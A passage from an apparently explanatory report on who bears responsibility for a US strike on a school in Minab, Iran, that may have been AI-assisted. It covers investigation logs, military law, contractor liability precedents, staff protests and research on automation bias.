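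xAI's Grok is another candidate besides Claude. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a US government brief revealed the military was using Grok in Maven for operations against Iran. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, reports that the government made the admission while defending Musk's data centre in a lawsuit. The article dates from June, so it doesn't establish that Grok was in the system on February 28.

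An investigator would start with the target's file, which should show who listed the building as military, when, and from what source. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the databases that hold such records. Maven's logs, if they are complete, would show who opened the file, what the software recommended and how long officers took to approve the strike. The prompts and answers would show whether anyone had asked Claude about the base or the school. The Pentagon or its contractors would hold these logs, since Anthropic can't see military prompts.

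If complete logs contained no such prompt, they would largely clear Claude. If there was one, the investigator would need to know whether anybody relied on the answer. Claude might, for example, have summarised an old intelligence report and repeated its mistake. To test whether a better answer was possible, someone would have to run the same version of Claude on the same documents. The military has the documents, but it had replaced Claude in Maven by September and might need Anthropic's help to recover the old version. There is no public record of whether the Pentagon has preserved all this material.

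### Commanders, inspectors and Congress

Under military law, the officer who orders a strike answers for it, even if software proposed the target. Commanders can also be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But an honest mistake usually isn't a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an investigation into whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school and would be full of children. The website and the satellite images strongly suggest that a practical check would have revealed this.

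Past cases suggest that punishment is unlikely. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. It did explain both attacks publicly, admitting the Kabul mistake within three weeks and publishing a long, redacted report on Kunduz after about seven months.

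The Minab investigation has moved more slowly, although the Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which was a sensible way to make it more independent. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. The command that carried out the strike could therefore delay the report on it.

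The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate separately and demand documents from contractors, but the defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security, provided Congress is told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others. A month later Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Those dismissals matter more under "any lawful use" contracts, because military lawyers now decide much of what a commander may do with a model.

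Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July. At the hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith had complained of "endless stalling". Questions like his put an official's evasions on record, but individual members can't force the Pentagon to produce Maven's logs. Hudson argues for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Civil aviation in the United States has a similar process, in which a board independent of the airline and the regulator investigates serious airline crashes and publishes its findings.

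### Cuts to the civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian deaths, after years of mistaken strikes. It planned to place specialists in the commands that run operations, give planners better information about the civilians around a target, and have people challenge the assumptions that lead to misidentification. The programme also created a centre to collect lessons from past strikes. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the programme had ended in 2025 and that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to approve strikes.

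Congress had written the centre into law, but it could still lose most of its staff and influence. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had sharply reduced its work assessing risks to civilians while it was also cutting weapons testing.

A specialist checking the buildings around the Minab base might have found the school's website in minutes. But more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, so even a full team might never have checked that building. The cuts also affect investigations after a strike. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 reported incidents of harm and had connected only Minab to American weapons. He may be right, but a weekend is very little time to investigate 39 incidents in a country where American investigators can't visit the sites.

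Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up an old type of error, in which nobody challenges a false assumption. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A military that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

The few available results are not reassuring. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017. The Pentagon is better placed to separate the two causes, but it has cut the kind of staff it would need to do so.

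AI could also help protect civilians. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note identifying the Minab building as a school. Some targeting experts want software that compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancy to a person. Current systems seem well able to do this. Lewis says such tools are lacking because militaries rarely ask for them.

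### Suing over an AI-assisted strike

The victims' families have little prospect of winning in an American court. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise from combat or in foreign countries. The military can choose to pay victims, but nobody has a legal right to payment.

Suing a supplier would also be difficult. The closest precedent arose after the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. It held that the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against in wartime, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly.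 Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors, particularly if they disobeyed the military's instructions. But a claim against Palantir or Anthropic over Minab would probably face the same objection.

Outside combat, suppliers rely on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

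- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

The first condition fits a frontier model badly. The Pentagon can specify a model's security, speed and test scores, but nobody can specify the billions of weights that produce a particular wrong answer. The court said that if an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way their hatches open. A military that licenses an ordinary commercial chatbot is in much the same position as that official.

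A supplier could reply that the Pentagon tests and approves each new version, and courts have accepted this kind of defence when the government approved a contractor's own design after a genuine review. But the Pentagon's tests examine a model's behaviour and don't involve choosing its design. The defence would be stronger if officials had asked for the feature that caused the harm. If the Pentagon required a model with fewer refusals, and the model then gave a dangerous answer that the commercial version would have refused, the developer could say it had built what the customer ordered. It couldn't make that argument if the model invented a map reference, because the Pentagon hadn't asked for that.

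This gives a developer a reason to let the military specify more, since each specification moves responsibility towards a government that is largely immune from suit. The condition about warnings creates a better incentive, because a developer that hides a known fault may lose its protection. Amodei's emails about Claude's limits would therefore help Anthropic in a product liability case, though the same frankness hurt the company in the dispute over its supply chain risk designation.

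The most likely plaintiff is an American soldier, or a soldier's family, after an accident in training. Soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, so the claim would have to be against the supplier. The plaintiff would have to persuade a US court that a model is a product, which is still unsettled, and then prove that a defect in it caused the injury. European Union rules that apply from December 9, 2026 count software as a product, which should settle the first issue there. Proving that a defect caused the injury would still be difficult, because the best evidence would often be in classified logs.

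### What each channel leaves open

A supplier has the weakest claim to the contractor defence under a commercial licence, because it sells much the same product to everyone. Its ordinary terms usually limit its liability to the customer, but they can't bind a stranger whom the product injures. A negotiated defence contract can require logs, incident reports and cooperation with investigators, which would be useful after a strike like Minab. But the supplier owes those duties to the Pentagon, so a victim's family can't invoke them.

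When a state builds its own model, nobody outside the state can cancel a contract or boycott a product. Responsibility is easy to assign in principle, because the same organisation made the tool and used it, but that organisation also holds all the evidence. An army running an open-weight model is in a similar position. In China, nobody outside the Party can demand an explanation.

### Staff and customers

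Employees and customers can act sooner than a court. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and some resigned. Google didn't renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise a little under seven years later.

The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir built the system the military later used in Iran. Google returned to military work well before it dropped the principles, starting with its share of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract. A smaller staff protest in April 2026 didn't stop the Gemini deal.

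OpenAI's staff and customers got a quicker result. Altman announced the stronger wording on surveillance by March 2, 2026, three days after the company reached its classified agreement. By then the boycott had helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. In September OpenAI told Biddle that the signed agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, so the change had lasted at least six months.

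The agreement survived, and Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The new wording protects Americans, who include many of OpenAI's customers and employees, but not civilians abroad. Public pressure seems to work best when the people at risk are also the people complaining, and the families in Minab could not put pressure on OpenAI by canceling subscriptions.

### Does a human decision-maker settle responsibility?

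Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision about a strike, The Next Web reported. Military officials often give the same assurance. It addresses who can be held legally responsible, since an officer, unlike a model, can face a court martial. But evidence is needed to show whether the officer had a fair chance to catch the model's error.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers decide whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission. An AI then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers weren't soldiers and no lives were at stake, so trained crews might do better.

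Experts are better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, they classified about 46% correctly, and inexperienced radiologists about 20%. The radiologists were doing a familiar task, without the danger of combat.

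Knowledge of AI may make people less likely to trust it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and people who knew more were less inclined to. Training should therefore help, though many of the Pentagon's new users probably have only a little knowledge.

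An officer who reviews Maven's output may need to disagree with it often. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system has probably improved since then. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That isn't how long each officer had, because many teams worked at once and had prepared some targets in advance, but Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small".

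People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right, and taking the computer away would not have saved the passengers on Flight 655. Navy investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing, while members of the *Vincennes* crew reported that it was descending towards them.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The officer who approved the Minab target may be an example. Semafor's report suggests that a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. That officer would still have to answer for the approval, but so should whoever left the database uncorrected for about ten years, whoever cut the staff who might have checked it, and the commanders who set the pace.
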